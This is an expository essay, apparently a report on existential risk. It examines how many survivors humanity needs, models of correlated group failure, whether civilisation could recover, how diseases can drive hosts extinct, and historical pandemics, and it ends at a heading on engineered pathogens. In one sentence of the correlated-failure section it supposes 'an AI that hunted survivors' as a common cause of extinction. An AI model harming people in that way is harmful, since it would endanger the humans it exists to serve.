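Some evidence also comes from real populations. Hanson chose 100 because groups of about 70 people seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the New World. However, settlers who died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so the successful groups are a biased sample. Rodriguez points to the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly. This suggests that a few hundred founders can carry enough genetic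 diversity for a population to recover. It is weaker evidence about whether a few hundred people could survive alone, since the Ashkenazi founders lived among much larger populations.

A few hundred survivors might therefore be enough for humanity to recover if they were in contact with one another, had usable land and had many children, though a few thousand would be much safer.

### A possible bottleneck in human prehistory

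If human ancestors had once survived in very small numbers for a long time, that would be better evidence than any simulation. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues claimed in *Science* that this had happened. They studied the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for roughly 117,000 years.

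The method counts how many people in a present-day sample carry each genetic variant. Some variants occur in one person, others in two, three or many. The proportion of variants in each group depends partly on how large the population was when they arose, so researchers can look for the population history that best reproduces those proportions.

Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula disputed the result in 2025 in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans During the Early to Middle Pleistocene Transition*. They found that a population history with the bottleneck fitted the genetic data worse than one without it. This seriously weakens the case for the bottleneck, which was based mainly on its fit to the data.

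Even if Hu and colleagues were right, their figure would not be a minimum for survivors today. It includes only breeding individuals, so the total population would have been larger. Those ancestors had also grown up finding their own food. Any population that fell to the same level and died out would be missing from the evidence, as with the failed settlers.

### Three imagined catastrophes

Rodriguez imagines three catastrophes that cause civilisational collapse and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation, rather than how few people are enough for recovery.

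| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None, as in a moderate pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

(One sentence in her third case has "fairly likely", but this looks like a slip, because her summary and final verdict both have "fairly unlikely".)

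In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere at all. If it did, 4 billion people would use up the food in shops and stores within several months to a year, and she expects them to fight over it. The fighting and hunger might leave 10 to 100 million people alive. The remaining supplies could last the survivors from a year to more than a decade. Rodriguez calls this time a "grace period", a term from the writer Lewis Dartnell, and people who had never farmed could use it to learn how. Between 1 and 2 billion people alive today already know how because they are subsistence farmers.

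Modern people might lack the skills to survive a collapse. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, whose crew of over 100 starved in the Arctic because they did not know the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. She replies that survivors of a collapse would have advantages that the explorers lacked, including knives, matches, plastic sheeting and libraries. She searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that could have saved several lost expeditions, and found nearly all of it. Learning a skill while hungry is harder than reading about it, but only a small fraction of the survivors would have to succeed.

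The nuclear winter in the second case makes farming much harder. Models of a war between the United States and Russia suggest that temperatures might fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Rodriguez expects mass starvation, but she also expects some farming to remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand until the climate recovers one to ten years later. She estimates that lethal fallout from today's arsenals would cover about 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere, a figure she gets by scaling down an older estimate.

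With 800,000 people left, food would be less of a problem, because the stores would spoil before they could be eaten. The danger is that survivors would be too scattered to form viable groups. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the land, each band would have to search an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to find another. For groups of 100, the area would be closer to the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. These estimates leave out oceans and mountains, and assume that people want to meet. Survivors might avoid strangers for fear of disease, though Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

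She expects natural shocks to reduce these 800,000 people to tens of thousands over the following decades. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, even without ruined infrastructure or a changed climate. Severe endangerment, as the term is used here, would begin at about that level, when at least 99.999% of humanity had died.

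These are one researcher's judgements, and she says she spent only about an hour on whether scattered survivors would find one another and another hour on whether natural shocks would wipe them out. Her verdict on the first two cases seems fairly safe, because so many things would have to go wrong. Her verdict on the third is much less secure.

### When separate groups share a fate

Rodriguez supports her verdicts with a simple calculation. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the fate of each group is independent of the others, the chance that all of them die out is

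0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

The result depends heavily on how people are grouped. If the same survivors lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance of failure, the probability of extinction would be 0.99^80, or 45%. Rodriguez considers 90% the highest reasonable chance of failure for groups of that size, which would lower the probability of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

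A greater weakness is the assumption of independence. Rodriguez acknowledges that any correlation between the groups would make her figures too low. Correlated failure, the loss of separate groups to one common cause, is easy to add to the calculation. Let c be the probability that something kills every group at once, p the chance that a group dies out for its own reasons and n the number of groups. The probability of extinction is then

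P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Suppose, for illustration only, that c is 5%. With 800 groups and p at 99%, P is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003, or about 5.03%. The common cause raises the chance of extinction from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 20 and accounts for more than 99% of the total. Doubling the number of groups to 1,600 would reduce P only to 5.00%, whereas halving c would cut it almost in half.

The common cause might be a disease that kept reaching new groups, a nuclear winter that lasted longer than anyone expected, or an AI that hunted survivors. It could also be an unknown fact about the world, such as how hard it is to farm in the new climate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that novices can learn to farm well enough to give each group a 10% chance of survival, and a 50% chance that farming is so difficult that each group has only a 0.1% chance. Each group's average chance of dying out would be about 95%, lower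 than the 99% in Rodriguez's example. If the groups' fates were independent, extinction would be practically impossible. But if farming is that difficult, it is difficult for all 800 groups, and the chance that they all die out is 0.999^800, or 45%. The overall chance of extinction is half of that, about 22%.

Rodriguez argues that a collapse would make survivors' risks less correlated, since travel would stop and people would spread out to find food. That is plausible for floods, droughts and local outbreaks, but separation gives much less protection against a global threat. She also notes that if, for instance, only one part of Australia were habitable, a single shock there might kill everyone.

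### Power laws and refuges

Hanson asks how often disasters as severe as these might occur. For many kinds of disaster, severity seems to follow a power law, at least over the range that people have observed. The chance that an event in a given period has a severity S greater than some level s is

P(S > s) = ks^−α

where k is a constant and α depends on the type of disaster. With a low α, very large events are not much rarer than moderate ones. Published estimates for deaths include 1.4 for terrorist attacks, 0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for outbreaks of whooping cough and measles. An α of 0.41 means that doubling the death toll makes an event only about 25% less frequent, while an α of 1.4 makes it about 62% less frequent.

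When α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the largest events. If the pattern continued up to the size of the whole population, most deaths from war would occur in wars that killed a large part of humanity. Hanson admits that this is a big "if". The data contain no wars that large, and some researchers doubt that a power law correctly describes even the wars in the data.

Extinction also depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. Hanson compares two possibilities. In his "hard cutoff", everyone is about equally vulnerable, so a disaster strong enough to kill nearly everyone will usually kill everyone. In his "soft cutoff", differences in wealth, health, distance and luck let a few people survive very severe events. The number of deaths D is then given by

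1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the total population and S is the death toll that the power law would give if the population were unlimited. When S equals T, half of all people die. When S is 99 times T, 1% still survive.

In an example where disasters are roughly as frequent as wars, the hard cutoff gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, or nearly 10% over a century. With the soft cutoff, the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people is about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 0.02% over a century. Hanson has no direct data to choose between the two cutoffs, so his figures are more useful for showing what the risk depends on than for estimating it.

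Whether refuges are worth building also depends on which cutoff is assumed. Under a hard cutoff, a disaster will almost never leave humanity just short of a viable number, so a few extra survivors would make no difference and prevention is the only useful policy. Under a soft cutoff, a small protected group might save the species. Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to watch the surface. In his example, halving the number of survivors humanity needs would reduce the rate of extinction-level events by about 25%, so he suggests that even a sperm bank could help.

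He would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they already use, rather than with engineers and computers, because a hundred people could not run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. They could take turns in the refuge to keep their skills fresh. Rodriguez is more optimistic and expects books and salvaged equipment to help a great deal. Their views differ partly because she considers hundreds of thousands of survivors, while he considers only hundreds.

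### Whether survivors would rebuild

Humanity might survive but never rebuild technological civilisation. Ord calls this unrecoverable collapse, an existential catastrophe without immediate extinction. Hanson thinks that even 100 survivors could lead to a full recovery within 20,000 years if they could eventually share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did.

Rodriguez examined the question in a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and later released with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She assumes that people lose both industry and farming and have to live by hunting and gathering. She argues that farming should return fairly quickly in a suitable climate, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago.

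Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, which would suggest that it was likely to happen sooner or later. Others attribute the industrial revolution to an unusual combination of conditions in eighteenth-century Britain, including cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that industry would take 10,000 years to follow farming if history ran again, and her pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years.

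She then accounts for what survivors would inherit. They could melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore, study abandoned engines and keep some knowledge of germs and the scientific method. She estimates that recovery would be 3 to 90 times faster than the first time, taking 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one. Much of the range is guesswork. For example, she assumes that surviving institutions and values might speed up recovery five to ten times, but calls this very speculative.

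To turn these times into a probability, she asks whether people would rebuild before a natural disaster killed them all. Her figures match a simple race between the two:

Chance of recovery = N / (N + R)

where N is the average time until natural extinction and R is the average time until recovery. For N she uses 870,000 years, a rate that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 from how long the genus *Homo* has existed. If R is 30,000 years, near the slow end of her range, the chance of recovery is 870,000 / 900,000, or 97%. If R is about 100 years, it is 99.99%. These are the two ends of the range that she reports in her summary.

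The result depends heavily on the choice of N. The same researchers also calculated a rate from the shorter history of *Homo sapiens* alone, and were almost certain that the average time to natural extinction was at least 14,000 years. With that value, the chance of recovery in Rodriguez's table is as low as 32%. This is a worst case, because the species has probably faced a much lower risk. But the record of the whole genus may understate the risk, because *Homo* survived while particular species, such as the Neanderthals, died out. A few thousand people recovering from a disaster might also be more vulnerable than either record suggests.

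Both versions of the calculation also assume that survivors will recover if they have enough time. Rodriguez lists several reasons they might not. Some essential skills may be impossible to learn from books and old machines. Survivors may have used up the natural resources that are easiest to reach, although Hanson thinks this would matter little. Knowledge may also decay while the population is small. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and that a craft improves only because a few become better. A small group has fewer pupils who surpass their teachers, so its skills can deteriorate from one generation to the next.

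When Rodriguez released the draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote it, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Her table includes a case in which recovery takes 300,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* took to industrialise the first time. In that case, the chance of recovery is 74% with the extinction rate for the genus and 4.5% with the worst-case rate for the species.

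## When a disease can kill off its host species

Infectious disease is one of the shared causes that could destroy separate groups of survivors. But a disease that infects only one species removes the hosts it needs to spread, and in the simplest models it always dies out before its host does. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) reviews the ways this standard result can fail.

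The result depends on density-dependent transmission, the assumption that individuals have fewer contacts as the population thins out. Below a certain density, an infected individual infects fewer than one other on average before dying, so the infection disappears while some hosts are still alive.

### Why an epidemic usually leaves survivors

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If an infected person has β contacts a day that could pass on the disease, and infected people die at a rate of γ a day, then the average case lasts 1/γ days and R0 is β/γ. For example, if β is 0.3 and the average case lasts ten days, R0 is 3.

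Let N₀ be the population at the start, S the number of people not yet infected and I the number infected. Under density-dependent transmission, nobody takes the place of the dead in an infected person's daily contacts, so

new infections per day = βI × S/N₀

Cases increase only while S/N₀ is greater than 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, cases peak when a third of the population is still uninfected. But many people are infected at that point, so S keeps falling for some time.

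Deaths occur at a rate of γI a day. Dividing one rate by the other shows that S falls by R0 × S/N₀ for each death, so it decays exponentially as the death toll rises. If z is the fraction of people infected by the end, then

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Maslov and Sneppen (2017), in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multi-host epidemic dynamics*, use this method to calculate how far an epidemic can reduce a population. The table shows the results for a population of 8 billion people.

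| R0 | Share never infected | Number never infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 476 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 16 |

A disease with an R0 of 10 that killed everyone it infected would still leave about 360,000 people who never caught it. Maslov and Sneppen note that the R0 of measles or smallpox could exceed 10 in a population with no immunity. R0 would have to be about 23 for the expected number of survivors to fall below one. But an R0 between about 11.5 and 14 would leave only 80,000 to 8,000 people, the range in which Rodriguez thought extinction might become more likely than not.

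The equations are the same whether infected people die or recover with lasting immunity, because either way they stop spreading the disease. If a share z of the population catches the disease and a fraction x of cases is fatal, the share that survives is 1 − xz. With an R0 of 10 and a fatality rate of 99%, nearly everyone would catch the disease, but 80 million people would survive.

Maslov and Sneppen cite a laboratory experiment in which a bacterial population fell about 100,000-fold after researchers introduced a virus that infects it. The population later recovered to about a tenth of its original size. A first epidemic can therefore reduce a population far below the level at which host and disease eventually coexist.

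### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This usually overstates the number of infections, because the disease often misses people with few contacts. With an R0 of 10, someone with a tenth of the average number of contacts would have about a 37% chance of escaping infection. If one person in a thousand had that few contacts, about 3 million of them would survive, eight times the total in the table.

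It also assumes that people do not change their behaviour, which probably overstates the toll as well, since people tend to avoid others during a deadly epidemic. *Infection-induced host extinction* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2025) models this by reducing the transmission rate as the number of infected hosts grows. But some reactions would increase transmission, such as fleeing from an infected city to an uninfected one.

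Other assumptions make the formula too optimistic. It leaves out deaths from hunger and from the failure of hospitals and water supplies, as well as infection from other species. The uninfected survivors would not be immune, but a second epidemic could not start straight away because, with an R0 of 3 and 6% of the population left, each new case would infect only about 0.18 other people.

The assumption that matters most for extinction is that contacts fall in proportion to the population.

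### When contacts stay the same

Under frequency-dependent transmission, each individual has the same number of contacts however many others have died. The risk of infection therefore depends on the proportion of the living who are infected, not on how many infected individuals there are per square kilometre. *Species decline and extinction* (2010), a paper on disease in shrinking populations, gives the example of hosts that move closer together as their numbers fall, leaving part of their habitat empty. People who gathered in one town after an epidemic would do the same.

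If every case is fatal, everyone alive is either uninfected or infected. The equation becomes

new infections per day = βI × S/(S + I)

The only change is that the denominator is now the number of people still alive. The number infected grows at a rate of βS/(S + I) − γ, while the number uninfected shrinks at a rate of βI/(S + I). The ratio of infected to uninfected people, I/S, therefore grows at the sum of these two rates:

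βS/(S + I) − γ + βI/(S + I) = β − γ

If β is greater than γ, the ratio rises without limit. The number of infected people cannot exceed the starting population, so S must fall towards zero. The remaining infected people then die too. *Slow-fast dynamics in a planar parasite–host model with an extinction singularity* (Borsotti, Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Sensi, 2026) proves this result in a study of how parasites can eliminate their hosts.

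If β is again 0.3 and γ is 0.1, and the outbreak starts with one infected person among 8 billion, the equations leave one uninfected person after about 190 days and 4 million infected people, all of whom will die. Under density-dependent transmission, 476 million people would have escaped the same disease.

New births would make little difference. Borsotti and colleagues add births and natural deaths to the model, both much slower than the disease, and find that host and disease can coexist only if R0 is very slightly above 1. At higher values, the host dies out.

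This result breaks down if some infected people recover and become immune. Suppose that 1% do, which would leave about 80 million survivors even if everyone caught the disease. The recovered people would also protect others, because some of an infected person's contacts would now be with people who cannot catch the disease. If M is the immune share of those still alive, the ratio of infected to uninfected people grows at a rate of

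β(1 − M) − γ

As other people die, M rises. Once it passes 1 − 1/R0 (two-thirds in this example), the ratio starts to fall. About 7,000 people would never be infected, in addition to the 80 million who recovered. In the equations, any immune fraction keeps S above zero, but in a real population the fraction has to be large enough to matter. If only one infected person in a billion recovered, the world would have eight immune survivors.

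*Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, a modelling study of how populations adapt to new diseases, finds that extinction is least likely when hosts can recover and become immune.

### Which model fits human diseases

Frequency dependence fits many human infections fairly well. According to *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, blood surveys for a range of directly transmitted human diseases are broadly consistent with an R0 that does not depend on population size. *Population models with singular equilibrium* also calls frequency-dependent transmission the more realistic choice for most human diseases. One possible reason is that someone in a large city may have no more close contacts than someone in a small town.

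However, ordinary towns and cities are a poor guide to a country that has lost 99% of its people. Some survivors might gather, but others would be too far apart to meet. Contacts would eventually have to fall, even if they stayed constant for much of the epidemic.

Experiments may not settle which equation to use. *Do fatal infectious diseases eradicate host species?* (2018) examines infection experiments on salamander larvae. Equations that allow the host to die out fitted the results as well as equations that rule out extinction. The two types of equation can agree closely at the densities people have studied but give opposite predictions for a nearly extinct population.

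### Other ways a disease can eliminate its host

De Castro and Bolker found that the factors most often cited in field studies as causes of extinction by disease are a small population before the epidemic and a reservoir, meaning another source that keeps the infection going.

A disease is more likely to wipe out a small population because the fraction that survives may amount to less than one individual. If a disease has an R0 of 10 and kills everyone it infects, the expected number of survivors is below one in any evenly mixed population smaller than about 22,000. The same disease that would leave 360,000 people alive worldwide could therefore wipe out a species confined to one island. If only a few individuals survive, they may also die out by chance, as after any other disaster.

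Allee effects, which make survival or reproduction harder as a population shrinks, can have the same result in a larger population. Suppose that an animal population normally numbers 1,000 but dies out if it falls below 200. A disease that would settle into balance with 800 uninfected animals does not threaten the species. But if the balance would be at 250, still above the threshold, the model in *Species decline and extinction* predicts that the population will die out. Its numbers fall past 250 to below 200, and the Allee effect then drives it to extinction even if the disease does not kill every animal.

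A reservoir removes the protection that hosts get from their own falling numbers. Maslov and Sneppen model a disease that spreads within one species and also passes from it to a second. Members of the second species survive only if they escape infection both from the first species and from each other. If either source alone would leave about 0.7% of them alive, the two together leave 0.7% of 0.7%, or about 0.005%. The second species can collapse even if the disease spreads too poorly among its members to cause an epidemic without the first species.

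For example, Ebola reduced some groups of wild gorillas in central Africa by 90–95% in 2002 and 2003. Researchers think the virus came from fruit bats, which it does not seriously harm, and then spread from ape to ape. The number of infected bats did not depend on how many gorillas were left.

The reservoir may also be soil or water. Sun and colleagues find that under density-dependent transmission, a pathogen that multiplies in the environment and greatly reduces its host's survival or fertility can eliminate that host. The last few hosts are then as likely to catch it from the environment as the first were. For example, the fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in bats can survive in the caves where they hibernate. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) report in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* that the fungus has eliminated several bat species from parts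 of North America since 2006.

The way a host species is distributed can help or harm it. A disease that passes between neighbours depends on local crowding, not on the average density across the species' range, so it can persist in dense clusters even when the species as a whole is rare. But gaps between clusters can stop the disease if no animals or people carry it across.

### Frogs, rats and devils

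The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which causes a fatal skin disease in amphibians, has done more damage than any other known wildlife pathogen. McCallum and colleagues attribute more than 70 extinctions to it and say it has endangered about 500 other species. The fungus came from the Korean peninsula and spread around the world through the amphibian trade.

Several of the mechanisms above work together in this case. The fungus spreads through water, so animals can catch it without meeting one another. Some frog species tolerate the infection and pass it to species that do not, and tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts. A vulnerable species may therefore keep declining long after it has become too rare to sustain the disease alone. Some species have shown signs of recovery.

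Two species of rat found only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean disappeared within about ten years of black rats arriving in 1899. Black rats often carry *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a single-celled blood parasite. Researchers found genetic traces of trypanosomes in museum specimens of the native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. People on the island also reported many sick native rats in the early 1900s.

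This is good circumstantial evidence, but nobody can now test whether the parasite was deadly to the extinct species. If it was, the native rats were at a disadvantage because they lived on a single island and the black rats provided a reservoir for the parasite.

The Tasmanian devil is a closer test of frequency dependence. Devils spread a contagious facial cancer by biting one another. The tumours make it hard to eat and usually kill the animal within a few months. Devils bite during mating and fights, and they still seek each other out when few are left. The paper *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* concluded that transmission might therefore resemble that of a sexually transmitted infection, with no population threshold below which the cancer would disappear.

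Borsotti and colleagues cite declines in devil numbers of up to 89% in some regions and earlier studies that predicted extinction. Other researchers expect devils and the cancer to coexist at low density, partly because devils now breed younger, before the disease kills them. McCallum and colleagues also report that some devils mount an immune response to the tumours and that genes linked to resistance have evolved rapidly. The simple model leaves out such changes, which may save the species.

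### How often disease causes extinction

Infectious disease contributed to 31 of 833 documented extinctions of plants and animals since 1500, or about 3.7%, and to the endangerment of fewer than 8% of 2,852 critically endangered species. These figures come from *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment* (2006), which drew on the IUCN Red List and published research.

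In most of these cases, disease was one cause among several. McCallum and colleagues describe the Polynesian land snail *Partula turgida* as one of the very few species whose final loss was certainly due to infection. A microsporidian, a single-celled parasite, killed the last known snails in a captive colony at London Zoo, but other causes had already eliminated the species in the wild.

The 3.7% figure is probably too low. Diseases leave few traces in extinct animals, and biologists rarely have specimens from both before and after an infection arrived, as they did on Christmas Island. The 70 or more extinctions that McCallum and colleagues attribute to chytrid alone are over twice the total in the 2006 count. Even so, there is little evidence that a disease of a single species can easily eliminate it. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reported no known case of a pathogen confined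 to one host driving that host entirely extinct.

The 3.7% figure is a share of past extinctions, mostly of species with far smaller populations and ranges than humans have, so it is not an estimate of the chance that disease will cause human extinction.

### Which conditions humans meet

Humans number 8 billion and live across six continents, so they don't have the small population that field studies most often cite as a disadvantage. Humans can also identify a disease, warn others about it and deliberately stay apart, which frogs and rats cannot do.

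In other respects, humans are more exposed. Many human diseases fit frequency-dependent transmission, at least in ordinary conditions, and travel connects otherwise separate populations. Animals are also a possible reservoir. Maslov and Sneppen note that more than half of the nearly 1,500 known human pathogens also infect at least one animal species. They recommend limiting contact with abundant animals such as rats, mice and small birds. Their model probably exaggerates this danger, because it assumes people and animals mix evenly, whereas many people have little contact with wildlife.

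The hardest condition to meet is that almost nobody survives infection. Even if everyone caught the disease, 800,000 people would survive if one in 10,000 recovered. Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely with that many survivors. They would be immune to the disease, although they could still die from hunger or other effects of the collapse.

People who had avoided infection by isolating themselves could safely come out once the last infected person had died or recovered, if the disease lived only in humans. If it persisted in animals, soil or water, they could still catch it when they came out, because they would have no immunity.

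## Natural and engineered pandemics

Disease has killed more people than any other kind of disaster, but no pandemic on record has come close to killing everyone. The worst killed half or more of the people in a large region but left many survivors.

### The deadliest pandemics on record

Nobody counted the dead in most early pandemics, so estimates vary widely, as they do for the Plague of Justinian, which struck the Byzantine Empire in 541. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that it killed 25 million people over the sixth century, more than 10% of the people then alive. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the first outbreak alone killed about 6 million, or 3%.

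| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | 6–25 million | 3% to over 10% |
| Black Death, mid-fourteenth century | 20–75 million | About 10% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 30–100 million | 2–5% |
| Covid-19, from 2019 | 7–20 million | 0.1–0.25% |

The Black Death killed a much larger share of people in the places it reached. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the share at over 25% for Europe, while *Black as Death*, a review in Inference of a history of the period, reports estimates of 40% to 60% for Europe and the Mediterranean.

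Death tolls are uncertain even for modern pandemics. Many deaths from Covid-19 went unrecorded, so the World Health Organization estimated how many more people died than in normal years. Its estimate for 2020 and 2021 was about 15 million, according to *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral duties to prevent such disasters.

The table leaves out the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, because nobody knows how many people lived there beforehand. These epidemics probably killed a larger share of the affected population than any others in history. Mexico lost around 80% of its native population during the sixteenth century, and some estimates for the Americas as a whole reach 90%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses in north-eastern North America of 86% among the Massachusett, 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% among the Western Abenaki. Several diseases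 arrived among people who had no immunity to any of them, and conquest and forced labour added to the deaths.

If a pandemic killed 98% of people everywhere today, about 160 million would survive. A natural pandemic on that scale is also hard to imagine, because there is no larger, separate human population from which humanity as a whole could catch new diseases. New infections can still come from animals, but they are not usually well adapted to spreading among people.

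The historical record is long enough to estimate how often pandemics on the scale of 1918 occur. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani and colleagues (2021) compiled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600. They measured the intensity of each epidemic as deaths divided by world population and by its duration. According to *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a summary from the medical school Duke-NUS, the chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 ranged from 0.3% to 1.9% a year over the period. At those rates, the chance of at least one in a century is between 26% and 85%. Outbreaks of new diseases may become three times as likely in the coming decades, according to the same summary.

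Some researchers think forecasts of this kind exaggerate the danger. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review from the University of Leeds, criticises a different model, from Bioworks, for making very deadly pandemics more probable than the historical record suggests. It argues that outbreaks have become easier to detect and that their number and death toll may now be stable or falling. Whoever is right, a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu would leave about 95% of people alive, so the frequency of such pandemics is little help in estimating the chance of extinction.

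### What two million years of survival imply

Human ancestors survived every disease, asteroid impact and volcanic eruption they encountered. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this fact to set an upper limit on the total extinction risk from natural causes, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ. The probability of surviving for T years is then

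P = exp(−μT)

The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. If μ were 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so the rate was almost certainly lower. To find a limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask which rate would have given the genus a 10% chance of surviving until now:

exp(−μ × 2,000,000) = 0.1

μ = ln(10) / 2,000,000 ≈ 1 / 870,000

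If the risk had been higher than 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving to the present would have been less than one in ten. The probability that the true rate is lower also depends on how plausible each rate was to begin with, so it is not necessarily 90%. The figure is also not an estimate of the rate, since two million years of survival would be even more likely if the risk were 1 in 100 million a year.

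The limit depends on when the count starts and how much luck we allow for. The last column of the table allows for luck with odds of one in a million.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit at 10% | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
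| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the limits range from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 8,700. Disease can account for only part of that risk.

The difficulty with this reasoning is that an extinct species cannot study its own history, so anyone who does the calculation will find a record of survival, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by assuming that humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could ask the question.

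If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. Imagine a species that has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going extinct each year and needs a million years, on average, to develop science. Nearly all such species would die out before developing it. The few that succeeded would mostly have done so within their first few thousand years, so their scientists would find that their species had existed for far less than 200,000 years.

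The bias is severe only if science could not have developed early, for instance if it always took at least 195,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also compared their limits with extinction rates from the fossil record, which the bias should hardly affect. The highest typical rate they found for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. This is slightly above the limit for the genus *Homo* but far below both limits for *Homo sapiens*.

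### Natural diseases in a connected world

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished since prehistory. The risk of an asteroid impact has hardly changed, but the way people now live could make a natural disease much more dangerous.

Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the differences between modern and prehistoric conditions seriously weaken the case for dismissing natural pandemics. A larger population has more contact with wildlife, and factory farms give animal diseases more opportunities to pass to humans. Air travel and dense cities then help those diseases spread. Medicine and public health reduce the risk, but prehistory provides no evidence about whether this reduction outweighs the increase.

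Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, objects that the historical record is biased. Baum illustrates one of Manheim's points with a disease that wipes out a small, isolated group early in human history. Such a disease would probably leave no clear archaeological trace, yet it could cause a global catastrophe today. Humanity may therefore have survived because people lived far apart, rather than because no natural disease was deadly enough to kill everyone.

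Manheim concludes that the risk of extinction from natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier researchers assumed. Baum goes further, writing that the evidence from prehistory is compatible with even a high continuing risk.

Starting the count when the world became connected shows the force of this objection. Ships have crossed the Atlantic regularly for about 500 years, and 500 years of survival give a 10% limit of 1 in 217 a year. If the count starts with the past century of mass travel, the limit is 1 in 43. Nobody thinks the risk is near that high, but survival alone cannot rule it out.

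Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the older record still provides some information. For a natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made it 14 to 870 times more dangerous, depending on which limit one uses. Most of the risk would then come from human activity. This is a fair point about how to classify the risk, but it does not rule out such an increase. If isolation protected people in the past, losing it might raise the risk a great deal.

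A stronger reason for reassurance is that no existing disease combines the highest levels of transmission, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie note. 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but that better sanitation, vaccines and general health are making them much less damaging, though it treats the question as open.

A natural pandemic might also cause civilisational collapse without killing most people directly. Prehistoric bands did not depend on supply chains, so their survival is no evidence of how well a modern economy would cope. In Baum's example, countries are cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while governments were still dealing with the disease.

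### Why engineered pathogens are different

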